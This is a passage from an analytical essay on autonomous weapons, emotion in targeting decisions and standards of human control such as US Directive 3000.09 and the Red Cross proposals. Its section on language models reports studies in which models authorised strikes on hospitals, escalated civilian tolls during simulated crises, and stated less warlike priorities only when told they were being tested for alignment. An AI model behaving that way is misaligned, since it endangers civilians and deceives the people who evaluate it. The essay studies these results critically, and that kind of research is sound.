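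Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, also worries that soldiers learn restraint by practising it and will lose the skill if machines take over the occasions for practice. Güneysu's main case is the "signature strike", in which American drone crews attacked groups of men in Pakistan and Afghanistan whose behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism, often without knowing who they were. The humanitarian record was disastrous even though a pilot made the final decision and other staff were watching the same video.

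Both examples raise doubts about the remedy as well as the weapons. Kitchener's columns and the drone control rooms had plenty of people in them. If a system can dull the feelings of those who work in it, adding another person may achieve very little.

Some direct evidence links numbness with killing. *A Survey of Military Combatants to Establish Self-Dehumanization’s Construct Validity* reports on 503 Ukrainian combatants who had used lethal force. Those who experienced themselves as emotionless, unreflective instruments were more likely to focus single-mindedly on killing. The survey cannot show which came first, and combat may well have numbed them. Focusing on killing enemy soldiers is also lawful, and many commanders would consider it professional.

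Studies of brain damage come closer to isolating the effect of emotion. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 short scenarios to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for feelings such as guilt and compassion. They also tested 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 with none. In one dilemma, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry, and smothering the baby would save everyone else. The six patients were more willing than the other groups to approve of smothering the baby and similar acts. The groups gave similar answers when the harm was less direct, such as flipping a switch to send a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five.

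Six patients is a tiny sample. People with this kind of damage also often have trouble controlling their tempers, so they are a poor model of Arkin's calm robot. Their answers may not have been worse, either, since they chose to save more lives. The difference between the two kinds of dilemma is more useful, because it suggests that feeling restrains people mainly when they imagine doing harm with their own hands. An officer approving a strike on a screen is much more like someone flipping the switch.

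### What survives if machines become more accurate

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may be more precise than soldiers and better at following the law, but still object to them. They share Heyns's concern that a machine would use all the force the law allows where a soldier might hold back. This concern is central to their case because the law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not oblige them to. They treat the freedom to hold back as part of human dignity and as fundamental to keeping war humane.

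Heller cites figures from the Vietnam War suggesting that about 90% of soldiers shoot at the enemy in combat. If so, replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons would remove the restraint of at most about one in ten, and some of those who didn't fire were presumably scared or confused rather than merciful. A tenth would still matter in a campaign that strikes a thousand targets a day. But the figure describes infantry in a firefight, and a targeting staff may turn down lawful strikes much more often, or almost never.

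A state could also program some of this restraint into its weapons. Commanders already give troops rules of engagement that are stricter than the law, and programmers could do the same, for instance by making a weapon ignore soldiers who are running away. But they can't write a rule for an exception nobody thought of, such as a man who has wandered out to enjoy the sunshine. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument is therefore stronger for unusual cases than as a prediction that machines must always kill everyone they lawfully can.

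Greater accuracy would defeat the objection that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. If the machines killed fewer civilians overall than humans did, the claim that compassion makes up for human error would fail too. Some of what Renic and Schwarz say about errors and updates would also matter less.

Their point about categories would still hold. A weapon is accurate if it hits what its users told it to hit, and somebody still has to decide how to describe the target. A perfectly accurate weapon told to attack every man of military age in a valley would do that. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument would also hold, and might be stronger, since a weapon that never missed would leave fewer enemy soldiers alive.

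People who support rehumanisation should be clear about which of these reasons is theirs. Anyone who wants it only because they expect it to reduce civilian deaths should be ready to give it up if the evidence shows that it doesn't. Supporters who want soldiers to be free to show mercy are mostly asking an army to protect its enemies, perhaps at some risk to its own side, which is a respectable request but harder to persuade people to accept.

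### How language models choose targets

Arkin envisaged a robot that would follow explicit rules. Armed forces are now also trying out language models for planning. These models learned from vast amounts of human writing, including writing about war. Researchers can use them to see how software with no comrades to avenge behaves when it has to choose targets.

The results depend heavily on the task. Models do well when they only have to recognise a rule. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military rules, and the best scored 95.4%. One question describes a strike likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct option more or less restates the rule of proportionality. Models are also good at refusing requests that are obviously illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi and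 colleagues, who gave eight models 322 prompts designed to draw out violations of the law of war. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, though real orders are seldom so openly illegal.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test. It gave nine models 136 situations from wars since 1945, with the names removed, and asked them to write a plan of action. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92% of the cases where a legal limit applied. The worst, a model small enough to run on a laptop, complied in 31%. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without any sign of having identified these as protected, while the large ones tended to make mistakes on close questions of proportionality. Across all nine, disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites another 27%.

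The models coped badly with conflicting information. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the information with conflicting reports, the best model's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from zero to one. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the others rather than grow more cautious. This is uncomfortably close to what the air-defence officers did, even though fear played no part in the models' choices. One weakness of the test is that the three models that did the grading, using checklists from military lawyers, were also among the nine being graded.

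*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated crises, 30 for each of three models, in which choices build on one another. In each run, one model played all six invented countries over 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Llama 3.1 attacked at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth.

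Those shares are less alarming than they sound, because each country could take three actions a turn, or up to 252 actions in a run, and even Llama averaged only 3.47 strikes on civilian targets. Half of the available actions were military, which may have nudged the models towards violence, and all three models have since been superseded. But the strikes tended to become deadlier within a run. Drinkall assigned an expected death toll to every strike on a civilian target or on one that served both civilians and the military, such as a railway station. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of a run to 27.7 in the last five.

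The models became more tolerant of civilian deaths as the crisis went on, a kind of drift that people usually blame on anger. They may have been imitating how crises unfold in human writing, or each strike may have made the next look more reasonable. Either way, a system can escalate without feeling anything. This counts against the idea that software must be safer because it has no feelings, though it doesn't refute Arkin's narrower proposal for a robot with hard limits on its targets.

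Good results in a test may also fail to carry over to real use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models how willing they would be to start a war, which is a different decision from choosing a target. The average answer was 20.72 on a scale from 0 to 100, but it fell to 7.29 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without that sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 of them when it was included. An army that tells models it is testing their ethics could therefore buy one because of priorities that the model shows only in such tests.

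None of this work compares the models with people. Drinkall suggests that comparison for future research, and Arkin's argument depends on it. Until somebody gives the same cases to a group of targeting officers, the 92% figure could be a reason for alarm or an improvement on human decisions.

### Dehumanised targets and public support

Public feeling might also restrain violence, if people object to how their government fights. Lushenko and co-authors used a survey experiment to test whether dehumanising the targets of American drone strikes weakens such objections. They showed a representative sample of Americans versions of a strike that varied in whether the target was presented in words or pictures and whether a human operator or a machine made the decision. They ran the same survey in Israel to see whether living through a war changes the answers.

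They used words for animalistic dehumanisation and pictures for the mechanistic kind. Lushenko expected the pictures to have more effect. If that were right, it would support the complaint about turning people into data points and give armies a reason to worry about what their own screens look like. If neither had an effect, critics would have to rely more on the argument that dehumanisation is wrong in itself.

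Neither Lushenko's article of November 2025 nor the abstract for a conference talk the following June, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies* (2026), gave any results.

The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a survey experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people learned about the risks of targeting and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in the four countries responded similarly to the information about risk, but the enemy's identity made no significant difference. This fits the earlier drone surveys, in which changing the target's race or sex did not raise support either. Members of the public seem to care less about who the target is than supporters of the dehumanisation theory might expect,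 although labelling an enemy a "terrorist group" is much less dehumanising than treating someone as vermin.

### Surrendering to a drone

Heller thinks compassion belongs to an older kind of war, in which soldiers could look into the eyes of the people they were about to kill. For a drone operator on another continent, Heller writes, the targets are little more than smudges on a screen. The war in Ukraine has produced some counterexamples.

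In May 2023, Ruslan Anitin, a Russian soldier, was in a trench near Bakhmut while Ukrainian drones attacked it. He pleaded with one of them by gesturing at its camera. The Ukrainians watching the video decided to try to take him alive, and a drone dropped a note telling him to follow it. He followed it across the battlefield and was taken prisoner. *The Wall Street Journal* later interviewed him. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. The brigade said the Russians held up a piece of cardboard saying they wanted to surrender.

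Nobody on the Ukrainian side was physically present in either case, so mercy evidently doesn't require presence. The crew had to be watching through a camera good enough to show what a man was doing with his hands, and they needed some way to answer him. A small drone hovering over a trench makes this possible, while an aircraft at 25,000 feet does not. Physical distance seems to matter less than how much the attacker can see and whether the two sides can communicate.

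It is less certain how much of this was mercy. The law forbids attacking anyone who has clearly shown that they want to surrender, so a crew that recognises a surrender has a duty to stop. But a lone man waving at a drone, with no enemy troops nearby to take him prisoner, is not a clear case. The crew could have read his gestures either way, and they chose to treat them as a surrender and spare him.

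Armies also have good reason to publicise these surrenders, because doing so encourages other enemy soldiers to give up. They have no such reason to release video of a pilot who saw someone pleading and carried on with the attack. One or two famous surrenders show that remote mercy is possible, but not how common it is.

In both cases, people controlled the machines remotely. If the drone over Anitin's trench had been selecting its own targets, his gestures would have helped him only if someone had programmed it to recognise them, or a person had still been watching and able to call it off. The episode is a reason to keep people watching, but no particular reason to move them closer.

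### When feeling restrains and when it inflames

Feeling seems most likely to restrain people who can see a particular human being and are in no immediate danger from that person. The soldiers at Anzio and the crew near Bakhmut were in roughly that position, and they also had time to think and were free to let the man live. A clear view is not enough, because the crews who carried out signature strikes could watch their targets too. A pattern had already marked those men as probable terrorists, so the crews could easily see them that way.

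Feeling is most likely to fuel violence in people who fear for their own lives or have just lost friends, and exhaustion makes this worse. Heller notes from the psychological research that people also direct anger at those who had nothing to do with its cause, so soldiers angered by a roadside bomb can later endanger a stranger. Being in a group does little to prevent this, since close-knit groups under threat tend to talk themselves into agreement.

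Feeling also matters little in many decisions. It cannot correct a wrong address, and it probably does little once approving strikes has become routine. The brain-damage study suggests that it may also be weak whenever the harm is abstract.

Heller reports that asking soldiers to suppress an emotion doesn't work and can even make it stronger, and that making people aware of their biases achieves little. The only promising method is to change the situation in which people make decisions, but Heller dismisses it for soldiers, arguing that armies can't choose the situations their troops face in combat.

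That is true of a patrol that walks into an ambush, but much less true of a headquarters, where the army decides how long a shift lasts and whether an officer whose friends died that morning should be approving strikes in the afternoon. If the army adds people to the process but leaves those conditions to chance, it has no good reason to expect fewer deaths.

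## Turning the call into a standard of human control

The call for rehumanisation is hard to write into a rule because an army can order how long an officer's shift lasts but can't order the officer to care about a stranger. A usable rule states who is bound by it and what they must do, and lets an outsider check later whether they did it. "Killing must remain a human decision" is too vague to meet this standard. "Nobody may release a weapon until a named officer has examined the evidence for the target" is much better, though it covers only a small part of what Wilson wants.

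"Meaningful human control" is the best-known attempt at a standard more specific than a slogan but less rigid than a checklist. It requires people to keep enough understanding of, and influence over, a weapon's use of force to be answerable for it. Governments, lawyers and philosophers have argued since 2013 about how much understanding and influence that takes.

### How a campaign phrase reached the diplomats

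The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 with a paper on UK government policy. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) credits the group with using it first, but *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini) points to an earlier use in a 2001–02 article on robotic warfare.

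Horowitz and Scharre report that Article 36 set three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing a given object as a target, the mission's aims, and the attack's immediate and longer-term effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

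The phrase was already a major theme in May 2014, when states held their first talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain why it spread so fast. People can understand it without technical knowledge, and it is vague enough for governments to support it while meaning different things. It also let diplomats discuss what people must do instead of continuing a stale argument about where automation ends and autonomy begins.

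The phrase is vague, and Horowitz and Scharre warned that it could end up as a pleasant-sounding platitude. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Asaro co-founded, tried to define it at the same 2014 talks. It wanted the commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and to be able to react to any change since the planning stage. It also wanted active thought about each attack, enough time for that thought, and a way to call the attack off quickly.

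Horowitz and Scharre object that this kind of control has hardly ever existed in war. Commanders have lacked a full picture of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, they argue, and nobody could ever call back a stone from a sling. They are right about the full picture, but the sling is a weaker example because a stone lands within seconds, while what the thrower saw is still true. A weapon that circles for hours may strike a street that has changed completely since launch, so being able to recall it matters far more.

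### Three definitions

Horowitz and Scharre built their own definition from weapons already in use. They imagine a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon. That person has no meaningful control over the weapon. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, but combines their readings with other knowledge about the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful and sensible.

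From such comparisons they derive three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- Operators have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the force has trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

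Under this definition, no one person needs to know everything about an attack. A pilot who bombs a pre-planned target can rely on the lawyers and staff who approved it, and each of them answers for their own part. This makes the definition workable for a real headquarters. The definition also requires only enough information to know that an attack is lawful, so an operator can have that information and still lack a fact that would have led them to spare someone.

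The two also thought that no definition could succeed if it ruled out weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. That is sensible advice for winning votes in Geneva, but it makes current practice the measure of what is acceptable. Many who want to rehumanise military decisions think current practice went wrong before anyone added AI.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven started instead from a theory of free will, according to which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. They derived two conditions for controlling a machine from this theory. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.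 Under the "tracing" condition, it must always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must be able to understand both what the system can do and that others may justly blame them for its effects.

In the earlier example, the commander wants to strike the warehouse because it holds rockets. If the rocket unit moves out and a displaced family moves in, that reason no longer applies, and a weapon that tracked it would hold fire. A weapon that responds only to the shape of the roof would still strike, even if an operator watched the whole flight on a screen that showed only the roof. On this account, a person at the controls is neither necessary nor sufficient for control.

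This definition explains better than the others why control matters, and it covers designers as well as operators, but an army would find it hard to use as a rule. The developer, the general and the pilot may each have different reasons, and the definition does not settle whose reasons count when they conflict. An inspector would also have no obvious way to test how well a missile responds to reasons.

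Amoroso and Tamburrini derived three roles for the human by asking what a person would have to do to answer each of the main objections to autonomous weapons. The human must serve as a fail-safe, stopping the weapon from breaking the law of war when it goes wrong. The human must also make accountability possible. Finally, the human must act as a moral agent, making the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property rather than leaving them to an artificial agent.

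To turn the roles into rules, they borrow a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, with small changes:

1. A human selects the target and starts any attack.
2. A program suggests alternative targets, and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects targets, and a human must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets under the supervision of a human, who can override it and abort.
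5. A program selects targets and attacks them on the basis of goals that people set at the planning or activation stage, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, written as "if–then" rules that take account of the weapon's mission, where it is used and how it works. Level 3 might be enough for an attack on a target that planners have already chosen and mapped, and level 4 for a gun defending a crewed ship. Abilities that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering or learning, would call for stricter human control again. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control.

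Armed forces sometimes move up the scale on their own initiative. An early version of the British Brimstone missile always searched for targets by itself within an area the operator had marked. That did not fit the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick out the target with a laser.

The scale shows who does what, but little about how well they do it. An operator who spends an hour checking a single proposal is at level 3, but almost certainly has more control than one at level 2 who picks from a list in ten seconds. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the quality of human involvement as a separate problem. They want operators to get understandable information about the machine's processing and an explanation of why it proposes a given action. A law that adopted only the five levels would omit this part of their proposal.

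### Whether a reliable weapon is already under control

One could object that a weapon that reliably follows its commander's orders is already under the commander's control. Commanders have always worked through others, and a tired platoon may follow orders less exactly than a well-tested machine.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defines this idea precisely. In his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur without that order. This does not require a person to approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre accept a similar standard. They consider missiles that cannot be recalled after launch to be under effective control, because a trained operator understands how they behave and where their limits are.

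The reply depends on conditions being "relevantly similar". Commanders can rely on a weapon's past performance only if they know that current conditions resemble those in which it performed well. That may be easy to know on the high seas, but in a town it becomes harder with every hour the weapon stays in the air, and an intelligent enemy will try to change the conditions. Software that learns from examples can also fail in ways that no person would expect. For example, researchers have altered the surface pattern of a toy turtle so that image-recognition software classified it as a rifle. If a weapon made such a mistake, its commander could truthfully say that nobody could have foreseen it, and human control would not secure the accountability it was meant to secure. Reliability also does not make up for a badly described target, as in the case of the house at night.

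So the objection defeats the demand for a human decision before every shot, at least where the commander can vouch for the conditions the whole time the weapon is active. But it doesn't justify leaving a weapon to search a populated area for most of a day. Whether a weapon can be used without a human decision before every shot depends more on how long it is active and how large an area it searches than on how good it is.

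### Appropriate judgment, the American standard

The United States uses different words. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive took effect on 25 January 2023. It replaced a version that Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defence (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

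The choice of "judgment" over "control" is deliberate. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The directive supports the general phrase with practical requirements. According to Horowitz and Scharre, those in the 2012 version include realistic testing against an adaptive adversary, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, limits on operating time, and training.

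The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. Some classes are exempt, including defences that protect a crewed ship from incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack, though people often think it does one or the other.

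The directive's current text may not last. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it, with yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check whether a newer version has replaced it. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the secretary about the dangers of a rapid rewrite and asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz, who had helped write the Biden administration's policies, was calmer and told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change".

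Congress may write part of the standard into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition, and adds some requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and take manual control. They must receive adequate data while it runs, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

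The directive requires a design that allows people to exercise judgment, whereas the draft bill would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" it. If an operator could have thought about a target but didn't, the department would meet the directive's design requirement but breach the bill's. Still, the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also assigned the task of checking that systems work as expected to a testing office whose proposed budget the Pentagon had just cut by two-thirds.

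Allied wording is similarly flexible. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a British requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The group of experts that meets under the CCW has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase accommodates both camps, but it leaves open what counts as appropriate, much as the old one did with "meaningful".

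### Command in place of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to drop "control" altogether. They think it suits simple machines and micromanagement. An enemy can jam the link between an operator and a machine, and constant supervision wastes the speed that an army bought the machine for. They take the phrase "meaningful human command" from a paper by Devitt (2023), who proposed giving weapons advance instructions, modelled on those patients leave for their doctors.

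Hepworth and colleagues base their own version on mission command, the command philosophy that NATO and many Western armies say they follow. A commander explains a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and trusted subordinates decide how to carry it out. The new proposal includes machines among those subordinates.

Their example is a robotic vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital under fire. The commander chooses one of three routes the vehicle offers and tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would lengthen the journey by more than 5%. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it is in a dead zone and the message doesn't arrive. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, on the basis that the commander's main purpose was to save the soldier, and the commander approves the detour partway through.

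That is a good outcome for an ambulance. But if the link to an armed machine fails in the same way, and the machine relaxes a limit on which buildings it may attack in order to serve the commander's larger purpose, it may have killed people by the time the commander hears about it. Approval afterwards is then worth much less. Anyone who adopts this standard for weapons would therefore have to separate limits that a machine may reinterpret from limits it must never cross, and would probably end up putting human control back into the standard.

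The case against control also depends on a strict definition. Hepworth and colleagues define control as direct oversight of a system's actions with the ability to intervene, which fits ICRAC's demands fairly well. But Horowitz and Scharre's three components do not require anyone to be able to intervene after launch. A commander who gave clear limits to a thoroughly tested machine, and knew how it would apply them, could satisfy all three.

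A deeper difference is who answers for the result. Hepworth and colleagues would move accountability from the individual operator towards the military unit as a whole, with its training, norms and doctrine. They argue that a chain of human decisions always leads up to the use of a machine. That is true and may help an investigator, but moving accountability towards the unit fits rehumanisation poorly, because a unit has no conscience apart from those of its members.

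### An unread list, a contemptuous crew and a ship's gun

Control concerns the link between what people intend and what a weapon does. Rehumanisation also concerns what those people are like when they decide, and whether anyone thinks about the person who may die. The two often require the same changes, as in the first case below.

Suppose an operator receives 60 proposed targets from a decision support system and approves them all with one click, without opening any of the files. This is level 3 on the scale, since a human has approved every target before the attack. The approval fails Horowitz and Scharre's definition because the operator is acting like the person in the room with the light bulb. It meets Article 36's requirement of a positive action but not its requirement of information. A senior officer who knew how the staff worked might still satisfy the tracing condition, which would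 help to assign blame but would not improve the decision.

American policy deals with this case less well. The software allowed the operator to exercise judgment, so its designers may have done all that the directive's main phrase requires, although the directive also requires operators to take appropriate care. It's also doubtful that the directive covers the software, since the directive regulates weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should now count as a weapon system in its own right. The case clearly fails the standard of rehumanisation, because nobody felt anything, judged anything or considered anyone on the list, and the operator's responsibility was only nominal.

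In the second case, a drone crew watches a group of enemy fighters for an hour through an excellent camera. The crew confirm who the fighters are and that no civilians are nearby, and they can divert the missile until the last moments of its flight. They also call the fighters vermin and joke about which one to kill first. The attack is lawful, and the crew have as much control as anyone in war has.

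The crew would pass any test of control that an inspector could apply. One could stretch the tracking condition to count respect among the "relevant moral reasons", but "control" would then mean little more than behaving well. Yet people who call for rehumanisation object to exactly this kind of crew, because its members show none of the respect that Sparrow asks of anyone who kills. The crew have the technical means to stop the attack if a fighter tries to surrender, but because they see the fighters on the screen as vermin, they may not notice that he is giving up.

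Extra control only helps such a crew carry out what they already want. It can even work against mercy. When the soldiers at Anzio let the German go, their sergeant lost a little control over his own men. To a commander, a subordinate who spares a lawful target is a source of unpredictability, just as a faulty sensor is. Rehumanisation would protect, among other things, a soldier's freedom to go against what superiors want, which no definition of control includes.

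The ship's gun is the reverse case. Sailors switch on a system such as Phalanx when they expect an attack, watch it work, and can turn it off. There isn't time for anyone to choose the individual missiles it shoots down. ICRAC's 2014 demand for deliberation on each target would rule it out, but nearly every other standard allows it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, for example, allow level 4 for this purpose. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defences of this type.

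Rehumanisation adds almost nothing here. An incoming missile has no dignity and cannot surrender, and pausing for reflection would put the sailors' lives at risk. People exercise whatever judgment is needed when they decide to switch the gun on and when they watch for friendly or civilian aircraft. Watching for aircraft is a serious duty. In 2003, early in the Iraq war, the American Patriot system mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft and killed their pilots. When there may be a person inside the target, all the reasons for wanting a human decision apply again, even though the machine and the level of human control over it are the same.

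### What to write beside a control clause

A good control standard meets most of the call's demand for contextual judgment. It requires someone with adequate information to decide on each attack, or at least to set limits tight enough that the judgment still holds when the weapon fires. It also meets much of the demand for responsibility by making sure that the people who answer for an attack could understand and influence it. It goes further than Wilson does on testing and training, which matter because an officer's compassion does not make an unpredictable weapon safe.

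A standard of human control protects dignity only in part. The third role that Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control keeps the decision about a person's life with a human, which would satisfy Heyns in many cases. But a standard that requires a human to decide cannot also make them respect the person whose life is at stake. It leaves out feeling altogether, which is probably right for a legal rule, since a duty to feel compassion would mostly teach officers to claim that they had felt it.

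An army can write into its rules the freedom that officers need to act on what they feel. Alongside a control clause, it could state that an officer may decline a lawful attack without giving a legal reason and without damage to their career. It could then count the refusals. If officers at a headquarters approved all 20,000 lawful proposals they received in a year, they would have had control under all the definitions, but it would be hard to believe that their humanity had made any difference.

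## Deciding which decisions machines may not take

Once an autonomous weapon is in the air, no officer has the chance to decline a strike, so a government has to decide beforehand which attacks it will leave to machines. Broadly, it can ban a class of weapon, restrict how its forces use the weapon, or rely on existing law.

A ban is the easiest of these options to state. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used one. But a ban also rules out some attacks that the law would otherwise allow. Restrictions suit systems such as Patriot, whose hardware is the same whether or not an operator makes the decision. But restrictions are harder to police, because an inspector can examine a weapon in a warehouse without learning how long it flew on a given day. Relying on existing law requires no negotiation, since the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution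 already bind whoever launches the weapon. Each state then works out for itself what those duties mean for a machine that picks its own targets.

Most supporters of new rules want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, an approach diplomats call two-tier. The most detailed version comes from the Red Cross.

### What the Red Cross would ban and what it would limit

Since May 2021, the ICRC has repeatedly proposed that states ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack human beings, and those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. All other autonomous weapons would stay lawful, within limits on the type of target and on the area, duration and scale of an attack. The ICRC also suggests keeping them away from civilians and under the supervision of a person who can step in and switch them off.

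The ban on autonomous weapons attacking people leaves the decision that a particular person may be killed wholly to humans. Whether the law permits killing someone can change within seconds, when a civilian joins the fighting or a soldier surrenders or is too badly wounded to go on, and a sensor may register almost no difference. If Heyns's argument from dignity is accepted, the ban would still be right even if sensors became excellent. Without that argument, the case for the ban rests on the expectation that sensors won't become good enough to detect these changes, and it will weaken if they do.

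The ban on unpredictable weapons preserves the commander's ability to decide on an outcome at all. A commander who can't say what a weapon is likely to hit has nothing to weigh when judging proportionality. Much depends on what counts as "sufficiently" predictable. Artillery shells scatter too, but gunners know roughly how widely. A commander using an autonomous weapon needs similar knowledge of its mistakes in the conditions where it will fly. The same software might therefore be acceptable over open sea but banned over a city.

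The limits on the remaining weapons each protect a different part of the commander's judgement:

- **Target type.** The ICRC would confine these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bridge or a lorry becomes a lawful target only through the way the enemy uses it, so somebody has to check that use at the time. A tank is still a tank an hour later.
- **Area.** A commander can only judge the risk to people in places that someone has looked at. Doubling the radius of the search means four times as much ground to look at.
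- **Duration.** What the staff knew at launch goes out of date as families come home and vehicles move.
- **Scale.** A commander may accept some danger to a farmhouse for the sake of destroying one rocket launcher. If the weapons can strike twenty times, the commander has accepted that danger twenty times over, mostly in places nobody thought about.

The proposal gives no maximum number of hours or square kilometres. A single maximum for all attacks would make little sense, but without one, an army that flies a weapon for ten minutes and another that flies it for ten hours can both say they have limited the duration. States could at least require commanders to write down their own limits before each launch, so that investigators could compare them with what happened.

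### A weapon that hunts people and a weapon that hunts radars

Suppose an army buys a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it detects a target and then dives into it. It can stay up for six hours and comes with a choice of two programs. One attacks anyone carrying a rifle, and the other homes in on the signal of a particular air-defence radar, much as the Israeli Harpy has done for decades.

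The Red Cross proposal would ban the rifle version even if its use were limited in area and time. Schmitt would probably agree with the army that an attack could be lawful if only enemy fighters remained in the valley where it wants to use the weapon. But the army knows only who was there when it last looked, and a shepherd may have returned since with a gun to keep off wolves. A fighter who surrenders by holding his rifle above his head, rather than dropping it, would also still fit the target description.

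If an operator watched the video and chose each man, the same aircraft would fall outside the ban, because a person would be selecting the targets. The operator might still choose badly, but could notice what the raised rifle meant.

The radar version isn't aimed at people, so the next question is whether its users can predict what it will hit. They need to know whether it can distinguish the military radar from one at a civilian airport, and what it does when the signal stops. Crews often switch a radar off when they suspect an attack. If the munition then flies on to search for another radar, the commander has launched a different attack from the one the staff assessed.

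With those answers, the commander can set limits. The staff know where the radar was this morning, so the weapon may search within three kilometres of that spot. The radar is on a lorry and could be beside a school by the afternoon, so the weapon may search for forty minutes, not the full six hours. It may attack only one radar. Someone checks recent pictures for houses nearby, and an operator keeps a link open to call off the attack. The link is the weakest of these protections because an enemy is likely to jam it near air defences, so the others have to be good enough without it.

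The strike will probably still kill the radar's crew. Nobody has considered them as individuals, and they can't surrender to a weapon that detects only their transmitter. Heyns might accept this because people deliberated about the attack beforehand, but Asaro might not, because he wants a person to determine that each use of lethal force is legitimate. The Red Cross draws its line according to what the weapon is set to find, and the weapon may also kill people it wasn't set to find. But the line does stop the weapon from chasing the crew when they run from the lorry.

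Some targets are hard to place on either side of that line. A munition set to attack motorcycles formally targets objects, though its users plainly want to hit the riders. The Red Cross limit on target types would exclude it, because motorcycles are not military by nature. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, addresses the problem more directly by calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people "either by design or in practice", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026), a UN news report.

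### What the expert group agreed in September

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the CCW, which regulates each kind of weapon through a separate protocol. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

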